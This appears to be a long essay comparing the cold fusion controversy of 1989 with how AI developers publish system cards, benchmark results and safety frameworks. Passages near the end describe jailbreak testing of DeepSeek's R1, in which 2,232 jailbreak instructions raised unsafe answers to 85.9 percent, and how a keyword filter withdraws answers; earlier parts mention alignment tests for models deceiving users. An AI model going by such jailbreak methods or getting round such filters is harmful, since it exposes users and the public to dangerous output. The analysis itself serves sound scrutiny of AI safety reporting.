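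The senior professors listened politely, but Goodstein could tell from their questions that they had not taken in what Scaramuzzi said. At most, they came away sad that such a good physicist was still obsessed with cold fusion. Goodstein did not blame them. He did not believe in cold fusion himself, because the theoretical arguments against it seemed too strong. But the experiments impressed him, and he thought they needed to be examined by "accomplished rivals intent on proving them wrong".

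The talk also showed the insiders' reluctance to criticize each other. Reports of excess heat from ordinary water counted against fusion unless a calorimeter was wrong, and other calorimeters might have the same fault. A hostile referee would have pressed the point, but Scaramuzzi said only that, in his opinion, those results "have not been consolidated".

One seminar is weak evidence for a theory about a whole field. Goodstein was also a friend of both Scaramuzzi and the Caltech critics, so he may have been more inclined than most to think that everyone involved was honest and competent. But his explanation does not depend on whether cold fusion is real, because a field with no critics will keep its mistakes, and outsiders will not notice any discovery it has made.

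### Inductive risk and the case against the gatekeepers

Messinger and colleagues blame this isolation on scientific gatekeepers (the editors, reviewers and panels who decide which claims deserve attention). Their main argument is about inductive risk, the harm that a mistaken verdict can do. They take this idea from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares an emergency room with a criminal court.

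An emergency room doctor who sends home a patient with a heart attack may kill him, while a doctor who keeps a healthy patient wastes some tests and a bed. Many of the people hospitals treat as possible heart attack victims therefore turn out to be fine. In a criminal court the worse mistake is to convict an innocent person, so the court demands strong proof and lets some guilty people go. The doctor and the judge may be equally uncertain about the facts, but they need different amounts of evidence because their mistakes have different consequences.

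Messinger and colleagues conclude that the energy department's 1989 panel answered the wrong question. The panel found no convincing evidence that the reported effects would lead to useful energy, but this lack of evidence did not rule the effects out. The panel should have asked whether there was convincing evidence that nothing of interest was happening, because wrongly dismissing cold fusion could have deprived the world of a cheap, clean source of energy.

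A little arithmetic makes the argument clearer. Let *p* be the probability that the effect is real, *B* the value of discovering it and *C* the cost of a test that would settle the matter. The test is worth paying for if

*p* × *B* > *C*.

If a test costs $10 million and the new energy source would be worth $1 trillion, the test is worth running when the chance of success is better than 1 in 100,000. This is a good argument for looking, but someone could accept it, pay for the test and still fully expect it to fail. The argument is also open to abuse, because the inventor of a perpetual motion machine can promise a trillion dollars too. So gatekeepers still have to judge how likely the claim is and whether the test would settle it.

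Ramsey pointed out in 1989 that believers in cold fusion could blame any failure on unknown conditions, so the convincing evidence against it that Messinger and colleagues ask for might never arrive. The physicist Frank Close has similarly argued that being unable to rule an idea out is not a good reason to pursue it.

But the panel did favor modest support for well-designed experiments, which is roughly what follows from the arithmetic. If American agencies then refused to fund anything that sounded like cold fusion, as Goodstein reports, they deserve more of the blame than the panel.

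The criticism of *Nature* is harder to answer. Messinger and colleagues think John Maddox's April 1989 editorial was mostly fair. They object to what the journal printed a year later, when Lindley wondered whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. He offered Lord Kelvin and Ernest Rutherford as models of scientific confidence. Kelvin had dismissed all of geology because he thought the Sun was too young, and Rutherford had called practical atomic energy "moonshine". Lindley acknowledged that both were wrong. In the same issue, Maddox declared the economic promise of cold fusion dead. Messinger and colleagues found no sign that either Lindley or Maddox had considered the consequences of a mistaken dismissal.

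They think the mockery did more lasting damage than the verdict. Scientists can revise a judgment when new evidence appears, but only if the people with the evidence can get a hearing, and Scaramuzzi couldn't really get one even from an audience that had invited him. In Maddox's defense, they note that he had taken a good deal of criticism for publishing a paper in June 1988 that seemed to support homeopathy.

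Messinger and Metzler have a stake in this. They belong to an MIT team with US government funding to study these reactions, and the Anthropocene Institute has paid for part of their work. All three authors call their history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased. Their interests don't much weaken their criticism of *Nature*, because readers can check it in the journal's back issues. Those interests matter more for their estimate that the gatekeepers had, "with high probability", rejected some interesting new science.

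Critics who dismiss AI developers' warnings as marketing could also be wrong, and "Safety claims: where the comparison with a discovery fails" discusses what harm that would do.

### A second hearing in 2004

In 2004 cold fusion researchers got a proper hearing, which was the best way to test whether their isolation had hidden good evidence. A group of them had asked the energy department to look at the field again, and a department official, Decker, told Physics Today that there might be "some interesting science here". By then the field had perhaps several hundred researchers, most of them outside the United States, and only about 150 people had attended its latest conference.

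Advocates of cold fusion chose the evidence for a Department of Energy review. Peter Hagelstein of MIT, McKubre and three others wrote a survey of the strongest results, which the department sent to nine scientists for review. Another nine spent a day listening to six research groups. The department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarizes all 18 sets of comments.

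The reviewers split about evenly on whether the cells produced excess power, a far better result than the field's reputation would suggest. Of those who commented on the evidence that the heat was nuclear, two-thirds did not find it conclusive, one found it convincing, and the rest were somewhat convinced. The advocates' best nuclear evidence was helium-4, which they reported in five of 16 cells that had produced excess heat. But the amounts were barely above background, and air contains helium, so a small leak could have explained them.

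Most reviewers on both sides of the question about heat agreed that nobody could produce the effect reliably, that the effect had not grown in more than ten years of work, and that many of the experiments were poorly documented. The threshold from the Rome seminar had not given researchers a reliable method either. The survey now gave a ratio of about 0.95 deuterium atoms per palladium atom.

Both Goodstein and the skeptics could find support in this. Poor documentation and weak controls are what one would expect of a literature without referees, and the reviewers thought the field would benefit from submitting its proposals and papers to peer review. But researchers who study a real effect for fifteen years usually learn to make it bigger or more dependable, and these researchers had not. Nearly all the reviewers thought agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals, but none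 wanted a special federal program.

Closed cells later removed one of the old objections without making the effect reliable. The deuterium and oxygen recombine inside a closed cell, so the energy that split the heavy water comes back as heat. The 1.54-volt correction in the Utah calculation is then unnecessary, and the excess is the heat output minus the electrical energy input. Greco (2021) recommended closed cells for this reason in *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*.

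The US Naval Research Laboratory had already used them in about eight years of research. *Low energy nuclear reaction research at the naval research laboratory* (2013) reports that a cell gave off much more energy than chemistry or the electrical input could explain, but less than 6 percent of the time. At 6 percent, another laboratory would have to run 49 cells for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, so the effect was too rare to convince people who hadn't seen it, even if those who had could not ignore it.

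### Google's experiments

Google began funding a re-examination of cold fusion in 2015. It assembled about 30 scientists at the University of British Columbia, MIT, the University of Maryland and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and spent $10 million, according to Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m*. The scientists tried two methods that used palladium and one that used metal powders and hydrogen.

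Unlike the University of Utah, the group planned to keep a low profile, criticize its own results thoroughly and only then publish, as Berlinguette recalls in *The Thunderbird Reactor*. Its main paper, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, appeared in *Nature* in 2019 and reported no evidence of the effect. The group added that the conditions in which cold fusion was supposed to happen had been very hard to create, so scientists might have dismissed it too early.

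Messinger and colleagues object that these experiments were not true replications, the same objection they make to the 1989 attempts. The lack of a written procedure is a weaker excuse after thirty years, because the people who believed in the effect had all that time to write one.

Some cold fusion researchers were also well funded. The Japanese trade ministry ended its program in 1997 after spending about $20 million, and the program's director, a former proponent, admitted that it had not achieved what the first reports claimed. Toyota's laboratory in France, where Pons and Fleischmann had worked, gave up cold fusion the following year after spending £12 million. Pons and Fleischmann never produced a cell that worked on demand, even with a laboratory built for them. Isolation can't explain that failure, though it may explain why outsiders ignored good experiments.

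### Fusion in metals since 2025

Cold fusion has since returned to mainstream journals, partly because researchers now ask a different question. In 2022 ARPA-E, the energy department's agency for high-risk research, set up a program of about $10 million for eight projects. The agency described the field as stuck because researchers needed rigorous results to get funding, but couldn't produce them without it. To address this, it favored experiments that looked for radiation over those that measured heat, and insisted on publication in leading refereed journals.

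The best-known recent result came from Berlinguette's group in Vancouver, with other funding, and appeared in *Nature* in August 2025. Their Thunderbird Reactor is a small accelerator that fires deuterium into one side of a palladium target, where some of it fuses. An electrochemical cell on the other side adds more deuterium to the metal. With this added deuterium, the researchers counted 15 percent more neutrons.

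Philip Ball, a former *Nature* editor, wrote that the result had vindicated the team. It supported their view that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying, but it gave little support to Pons and Fleischmann. The accelerator causes the fusion in the ordinary way, by driving nuclei together at high speed, and the neutrons are what physicists expect. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) points out that the reactor also uses far more energy than it produces.

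The 2025 preprint *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*, by Karahadian, Munday and colleagues, makes a more surprising claim. The fusion rate should fall exponentially as a deuterium beam slows down, because the nuclei repel each other and slower ones are less likely to get close enough to fuse. The researchers found that in metal foils the rate leveled off below about 2,500 electronvolts, and that at the lowest energies it was more than 10¹⁸ times what theory predicts for bare nuclei.

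The predicted rate is so close to zero that even that enormous multiple of it is small, and Messinger and colleagues describe their rates as low. The experiments also weren't cold in the 1989 sense. A deuterium nucleus at 2,500 electronvolts has about 100,000 times the thermal energy an atom typically has at room temperature, which is about 0.025 electronvolts. The 2004 reviewers had judged such beam experiments favorably, though many thought them peripheral to cold fusion. Messinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper in *Physical Review X* that reports signs of a new channel, or way for two deuterium nuclei to react, at very low energy. If that result holds up, it would be interesting nuclear physics, but it would not show that the Utah cells had produced heat by fusion.

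Researchers still claim to measure excess heat, and a few of these claims have passed peer review, including one that a Japanese group published in the *Japanese Journal of Applied Physics* in 2024. *Measurement of radiant spectrum for excess heat generation in NiCu and Ni* (Kasagi, Itoh and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.1 watts of excess heat from a thin film of nickel and copper at roughly 800 °C. One co-author works for Clean Planet, a company that hopes to sell boilers based on the effect and has not released a working reactor. The film contained ordinary hydrogen, which in 1989 was the control and was not expected to produce excess heat. So even if the measurement is right, it can't confirm the deuterium fusion that Pons and Fleischmann claimed.

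The refereed work so far supports the modest conclusion that a metal can change how often deuterium nuclei fuse when a machine drives them into it. Physicists can study this without embarrassment, and Physics World covered it as ordinary news in August 2026 (Feldman 2026, *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*). Nobody has yet shown, in a way other laboratories can repeat, that a cell like the one in Utah produces heat by fusion.

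### Lessons for other unrefereed work

An unrefereed literature can lose its critics, and better work may not win them back. AI developers' reports are in no immediate danger of this, since twelve people reviewed OpenAI's account of GPT-4 even though nobody could make the company reply. But according to the argument from cold fusion, such reports deserve little trust until referees have examined them. If outside experts stopped reading the reports for that reason, they would open the second scrutiny gap while complaining about the first. The people best able to find mistakes would leave, and the developers' own staff, like the researchers at Maui, would have to criticize each other in front of a hostile public or keep quiet.

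The other lesson is that a lack of refereeing removes one reason to believe a claim but is not in itself evidence that the claim is false. It would be evidence if true claims usually went to referees and false ones usually did not, or if several journals had read a particular paper and rejected it for its errors. But when journals turn away a whole subject, good and bad papers alike go unrefereed. The same happens when a company posts all its reports on its own website and sends none to a journal.

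## How AI developers publish their findings

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics to AI research with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing their breakthroughs. After the release of ChatGPT, however, the top firms began asking employees to keep their accomplishments secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. The companies still had models to sell and announced them on their own websites. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek write in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main way to establish what a model can do.

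In July 2026 John Ioannidis's research group released a preprint on the publications of 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion), excluding blog posts and technical reports. A count like this misses much of what these companies tell the public, and it can't show how well outsiders have examined the documents in which companies announce their models.

According to premise 3, those documents reach the public with as little scrutiny as the Utah claim did. The weak reading, that no referee has seen them, is true of nearly all of them. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model is an exception, discussed in "What refereeing adds to an AI report, and what it misses". Whether the strong reading is also true, that they get as little scrutiny overall as the Utah claim did, depends on what a company releases and what outsiders can do with it.

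### A system card from cover to changelog

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a favorable case for the developers, because it is long and detailed and came out on the day of the release. Its title page gives the date and Anthropic's web address but lists no authors, whereas the Utah note named two of its three. At two minutes a page, the card's 319 pages would take more than ten hours to read, so anyone who first saw it on the morning of 9 June would still have been reading when customers started using the model.

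Even regular readers of these documents don't read them in full. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, passes quickly over whatever had changed little since the cards for earlier models, and admits that at such a length "you have to say 'okay sure' and skip over various things". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the LessWrong review of the September card for Fable 5.1, also concentrates on what was new. This is a sensible way to read a 319-page document, but a mistake that Anthropic carried over from an older card could escape notice for a long time.

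The card covers more than a scientific paper would. One part is about dangerous abilities and includes a test of the model's knowledge of virology. Others describe the filters, the model's ordinary abilities and its "alignment", meaning how closely it behaves as its developer intends. The tests of ordinary ability include Vending-Bench, in which the model runs a simulated vending machine business.

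Anthropic's June alignment assessment used automated tests for behavior such as deceiving users or helping them do harm. The launch announcement reported that Mythos 5 showed about as little of this behavior as the older Claude Opus 4.8, a low level, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because it has the same underlying model. That inference is reasonable, but the July card for Claude Opus 5 added another. It noted that Opus 5 showed no new alignment problems and was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. If the June assessment was too generous, the July one may be too.

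Anthropic told readers much less about how it had made the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count (a measure of the model's size), architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. This omission does less harm than the missing palladium recipe did in 1989. Chemists had no Utah cell to examine, so they needed the recipe to build their own, whereas an outsider can learn a lot about Fable 5 by using it.

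Outsiders also contributed to the card, but readers got most of their findings through Anthropic. These outsiders included the British institute, the bug bounty hunters and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that contributed to the virology test. Anthropic did not note the center's contribution until two days after publication. In April, Anthropic had corrected the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the day after publishing it. It changed its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, a group that studies the welfare of AI systems, to match the latest version of the group's report. It also removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that a different model had written.

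These corrections appear in a dated changelog at the front of each card. Most are small. In June, for example, Anthropic corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 was reported to have done best on Vending-Bench from "max" to "high". But one entry records a change to the product itself. The first version of the card described a safeguard for requests to help develop other advanced language models. Within two days, Anthropic had changed the safeguard to pass such requests to an Opus model and had updated the card. A critic who tested the original safeguard on 9 June and published a week later would have described one that was no longer in use.

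### The results that reach the announcement

A launch announcement has room for only a few of the results in a 319-page card, and the company chooses which to include. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in the announcements for 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2 percent) were each used by only one developer, and 89 each appeared in only one release. Even the most popular benchmark, AIME 2025, a set of problems from a high school mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

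When companies choose which benchmark results to publish, it is hard to compare two models from their announcements, and a company can benefit without publishing a false number. If two equally good models take the same 20 benchmarks and luck decides which one scores higher on each, there is about a 99 percent chance that each model will lead on at least five. Each company could then publish five true results in which its model beats the other.

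Companies also disagree about what the tests measure. Researchers designed LiveCodeBench to test programming, but only 53.7 percent of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes offered it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers also reported their models' scores on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created, including ten from OpenAI.

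Outside criticism also had little effect on what companies highlighted. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that the peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular benchmark of very hard academic questions. More than 60 percent of the benchmark's mentions in that year's announcements came after FutureHouse published its estimate.

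Baack and colleagues conclude that developers now use the benchmarks they highlight less as standard measurements than as flexible ways to tell a story of progress. That fairly describes the announcements, but the study covered only those and excluded system cards, so a score missing from an announcement may still be in the card. Some of the variety also comes from turnover, since more than a quarter of the benchmarks in use first appeared in 2025, and companies drop old tests once most models do well on them.

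The study found no benchmark for safety or bias in any of the announcements. Developers usually reported these results in their system cards instead, which fewer people read. Anthropic's 2026 announcement of Fable 5 did better in this respect because it included a graph of misaligned behavior and referred readers to the relevant section of its system card.

Utah's announcement had the same weakness. Pons's paper contained more modest numbers than the one he gave reporters, but few of the people who heard the claim on television would read the paper.

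### Scores without the settings

To repeat one of the announced tests, a reader needs the benchmark, access to the model and the settings. The settings include the exact wording of the instructions, the limit on the length of the answer and the "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Changing any of these settings can change the score.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each included the minimum information needed to reproduce it. Of these results, 96.5 percent lacked at least one item. Where a developer and an outside organization had both reported comparable results, the outside organizations had filled in 16.6 percent of the relevant fields and the developers none.

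The missing settings matter more because readers can rarely compare scores from different groups. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. When more than one organization reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in 51.9 percent of cases.

These numbers probably make developers look a little worse than they are, because the data came from a shared repository that may lack settings a company mentioned deep in a PDF. A difference between two scores doesn't show that either is wrong, because both groups may have tested honestly with different settings. Many of the failed cold fusion replications of 1989 left the same doubt, because the original experiment was so poorly described.

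Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. They asked the companies to report on their own practices, and compiled the information themselves for the six that did not, including Anthropic. They found that companies tested their main models extensively but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which readers would need to know to rule out data contamination.

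The average score was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of this drop may come from changes to the index, because the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added four companies that all scored in the bottom half. Still, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored lower than in 2024, by an average of 15.5 points. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

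A high score means that a company disclosed a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that any of it is correct. Many of the indicators, such as energy use, also have little to do with whether a reader can trust a test result. The index is more useful here as evidence that practices vary widely and that the public cannot count on getting a card like Anthropic's. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

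Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the most capable models as now the least transparent. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer disclose basic facts, such as the size of the training data, about some of their largest systems.

### Quiet changes to the safety rules

The safety part of a system card depends on the company's *safety framework*, a document that sets out how the company will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, which tests it will run and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. When a company reports that a model is below a threshold, the reader needs to know where the threshold is and whether the company has changed it.

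For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' frameworks. He traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions and compared the actual changes with each company's own account of them. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggered it or how strongly it bound the company.

xAI made four of the revisions and published no account of any of them. The other eight contained 392 material changes. The companies' accounts entirely omitted 118 of these, or 30 percent. For another 134, the accounts mentioned the general subject but not what had happened to the commitment. Counting both groups as omissions raises the rate to 64 percent.

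Excluding new commitments, 75 percent of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies made 70 percent of these changes silently, compared with 52 percent of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

Google DeepMind originally applied one of its thresholds to a model that sped up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", and the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation, and OpenAI's 12-item changelog omitted the change.

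Fleischmann and Pons did something similar when they moved their gamma-ray peak between drafts without explaining why. They changed a piece of evidence, whereas the companies were changing the standard by which they judge the evidence. A reader who checked only the test results would have no reason to notice that the standard had changed.

The 64 percent figure is approximate. Zhu was the only human coder, and Claude models did the first coding and all the checks on it. They often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part. Counting whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments lowers the rate to 49 percent. Using Anthropic's models to grade Anthropic's documents could bias the results, but there is no obvious sign of favoritism, since the company's two revisions in the main sample had rates of 56 and 67 percent. Zhu does not accuse anybody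 of concealment, because the people who write changelogs may just describe the changes they care about most.

An easy remedy for unannounced changes is to publish a marked-up copy showing every alteration, as Anthropic did for five of the seven revisions of its framework. It did not do so for the largest revision, which contained 86 material changes. By the stricter count, 58 of these were unannounced, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

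California and the European Union now require companies to explain their revisions, but companies can comply with a general explanation that does not identify each change. The share of changes that went unmentioned was 60 percent in the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to judge the law by, but they show no sign yet that requiring an explanation has helped.

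### Utah and Fable 5 compared

| Feature | Utah, 1989 | Claude Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | The university wanted patents, and within weeks its president was asking Congress for money | Anthropic sells access to the model and had competitors to beat |
| Timing | The press conference came 18 days before the paper | The announcement, the system card and the product came out on the same day |
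| Detail released | A short note with vague instructions and no ordinary-water control for the heat | 319 pages on the model's behavior, but not its size, architecture or training data |
| Access for outsiders | No working cell to test, though a university team later took detectors into Pons's laboratory | Some testing before release, and paying customers afterward |
| Correction of errors | One peak moved without explanation, and the journal printed a list of corrections months later | A dated changelog two days after release, though companies often revise their safety frameworks quietly |

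The two cases are most alike in the first row. Fable 5 cost customers $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $50 per million output tokens, so Anthropic stood to earn money from a good impression immediately, while the University of Utah could only hope to earn money from one. A financial interest is a reason to want someone else to check a claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

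The AI company does better in the other rows, and much better in some. If Pons and Fleischmann had handed out 319 pages of measurements on 23 March and sold cells to anyone who wanted one, the dispute might have been settled within a week. The strong reading of premise 3 is therefore wrong about much of the card, particularly the parts on the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

Anthropic's announcement of its genomics result more closely resembles the 1989 cold fusion press conference, because it came before the work was published. Anthropic made striking claims, including that the new model was 100 times smaller than the one in *Science*, but other biologists had no paper from Anthropic to examine.

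Outsiders' access to an AI model is also less dependable than the table suggests. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a Bike4Mind page that archives the card, attributes the suspension to an export-control directive from the US government. Until access returned, people could read about the models but not check anything themselves, whereas a chemist who bought a palladium rod in 1989 could keep using it.

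Anthropic sets the conditions for outside testing even when the model is available. Because of the filters, a researcher who asks about biology or cybersecurity may be testing a different, weaker model. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic lets people with legitimate work in these fields apply for adjusted safeguards. It also requires that data from the Fable models be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring, so outside testers can't keep their questions entirely private.

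Physicists in 1989 had another advantage because the missing neutrons showed them that something was badly wrong. AI researchers have rough formulas, called scaling laws, that use a model's size and the amount of its training data to estimate how well it will predict text. But Anthropic withheld both numbers, and even with them the formulas would not show whether a filter can stop a determined criminal, so a false result about a filter might look plausible.

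### Why companies don't use journals

The most convincing reason for avoiding journals is speed. According to Baack and colleagues, the main AI conferences, which referee papers as journals do, take five or six months to publish a submission. If Anthropic had submitted its Fable 5 card on 9 June, the card would have appeared in November or December. By then Fable 5 would have been two versions out of date, because Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 followed.

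This is a good argument against making every release wait for a journal, but a weaker one against refereeing altogether. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 on its automated alignment assessment, so the same kind of test can evidently be used on more than one model. Referees could examine the test once while the company continued to release models. Publishing first and refereeing later is also normal elsewhere in the field. Wan and colleagues released their transparency index in December 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it the following year. The deadline is also partly the company's own choice, as it was in Utah, where the university hurried more because of patents and Steven Jones than because the public needed to know in March.

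Companies also have secrets to protect, since a rival could learn from a full account of how they train their models. In its GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for not giving the model's size or describing its training data. Peer review might make the problem worse, because many of the people best qualified to referee such a paper work for competitors. Jones was a competitor of the Utah chemists when he reviewed their funding proposal, and the review led to a dispute between them.

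But secrecy explains only some of the omissions. A competitor gains little from knowing the temperature setting for a benchmark, or what percentage of the test questions appeared in the training data. IBM is the only company in the index that gives outsiders, such as auditors, access to its training data. Its example shows that a company can disclose far more than most do and remain in business. OpenAI and Anthropic might not be able to do the same, though, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may reward openness more than ordinary consumers do.

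The danger of misuse is a better reason to withhold certain details. If a tester finds a sequence of prompts that gets past a biology filter, printing it in a journal would be irresponsible. "Safety claims: where the comparison with a discovery fails" covers how companies report tests of dangerous abilities. But a referee can read details that are withheld from the public, and Anthropic had let a British government institute attack its filters before the launch. Misuse is also a poor reason to leave out a comparison with other models on an ordinary coding test.

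Companies also need journals less than academics do. A young chemist has to publish in good journals to get a job, and even Pons and Fleischmann wanted a paper in print to support their claim to priority. An AI company can publish results on its own website, and Baack and colleagues observe that researchers and the public accept such results as the state of the art. Sending them to referees afterward would risk an unfavorable report that could hurt sales, while a favorable one would add very little.

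## What refereeing adds to an AI report, and what it misses

Readers of AI reports might gain a lot from refereeing, as is assumed in premise 4, even if the companies have little to gain. Experts have given two well-known reports something like a referee's review. One group reviewed OpenAI's report on GPT-4 after its release, and the Chinese company DeepSeek submitted its paper on the R1 model to *Nature*. Editors have also tested refereeing by sending the same paper to two sets of referees, or by planting errors in a manuscript to see who would notice.

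### Twelve reviewers and no editor

Gallifant and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4 report much as a journal would have. They added line numbers so that reviewers could cite particular passages, and recruited specialists in computing, law, public health, bioethics and several other fields. Each reviewer read the report alone and was given a list of criteria, but could comment on anything. The group then sorted the comments by subject without dropping any.

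The reviewers credited OpenAI with spending time and money on a document that few GPT-4 users would open, and with discussing the model's risks at length. OpenAI had also named its outside testers and admitted that they came mostly from Western countries and traditional universities.

Most of the complaints were about things OpenAI had left out. It had trained GPT-4 partly on people's ratings of its answers, without describing who those people were or what instructions they had. It reported impressive results on multiple-choice exams, although people often want a short written answer from a chatbot. It published summary statistics and sample outputs, but no full set of prompts and responses for others to rescore. The reviewers noted that the developers of two medical models, one of them Google's, had disclosed much more. They also pointed to the source files of early drafts, which showed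 that OpenAI had heavily cut the section on toxic content before publication.

By their own account, the reviewers had limited access to the model and relied mostly on what OpenAI had written. They could see that an estimate of uncertainty was missing, but they could hardly have found out whether a printed score was correct, and none of their main criticisms was that OpenAI had got a result wrong.

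The reviewers also couldn't make OpenAI fill the gaps. GPT-4 had been available for ten months when the review came out, and businesses in finance and health care were already using it. The reviewers called for more openness about data and a regular process for reviewing industry research. Their advice doesn't seem to have had much effect, since OpenAI's score in the transparency index fell between 2024 and 2025.

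### What *Nature*'s referees got from DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model for mathematics, programming and similar tasks, in January 2025, along with a preprint. US stocks fell on the news that a Chinese start-up had cheaply matched expensive American models. The refereed paper appeared in *Nature* on 17 September. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

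The training method explains one of the doubts about the paper. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek then adjusts the model to make each attempt more or less likely in future, depending on its "advantage":

*A* = (*r* − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation)

If 3 of 15 attempts are right, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. If all 15 are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the method therefore needs a model that already guesses right some of the time.

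DeepSeek's base model could do that, and it was fair to ask how it had learned to. In January, the press reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the base model had learned from the web, which already contained plenty of AI-generated text.

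The supplement to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes an experiment on a small model released in August 2024. The team chose it because it came out a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have picked up that model's reasoning from the web. After about 10,000 steps of the new training, it solved 22.3 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a high school math contest, compared with 7.9 percent for a conventionally trained version.

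The experiment is good evidence that the method works without OpenAI's examples, but R1 could still have seen some. Lewis Tunstall, another of the referees and an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be 100 percent sure it hadn't. He was reassured because other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's recipe, and it seemed to work well enough without OpenAI's examples. So even a referee relied partly on replication, which other laboratories could attempt because DeepSeek had published its preprint and weights months earlier.

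DeepSeek also described how it had tried to prevent data contamination. It removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. A copy of a question with every tenth word changed would still pass the filter. DeepSeek acknowledged that its method could not stop paraphrases, and that benchmarks from before 2024 might be contaminated.

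A contest that did not exist during training is a cleaner test. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME and 75 percent of those in the 2025 AIME, which students took after the model's release. If R1 had mainly memorized old answers, its score should have dropped much more. The difference could easily be luck, since one problem in a contest of 15 is worth almost seven percentage points.

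The referees' comments also led DeepSeek to say more about safety. At least part of the supplement's safety report was written after the preprint, because it includes scores the team took from a public website in April. For one test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions on subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm. The team asked the questions plainly, then combined them with jailbreaks drawn from a collection of 2,232 instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. Another AI model judged the answers.

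| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

The filter looks for suspicious keywords and sends conversations containing them to a second model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. It protects people who use DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads R1 gets the model in the first row, without the filter. No company would choose to put 85.9 percent in a launch announcement, but developers considering building on R1 need to know that figure.

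The supplement also gave the first figure for the cost of training R1, about $294,000 on top of some $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek toned down language that had made the model sound human.

*Nature* argued in an editorial the next day, *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), that refereeing AI models makes the papers clearer, ensures that they cover safety, and restrains hype in an industry whose claims outsiders often can't verify. As a journal, *Nature* has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the R1 paper is evidence for most of it.

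### What the referees let through

Some mistakes survived refereeing. *Nature* posted the supplement unedited, and in it DeepSeek-AI writes, "We did the data contamination in pre-training", when it clearly means the opposite. In the discussion of jailbreaks, the team swaps R1's and o1's refusal rates.

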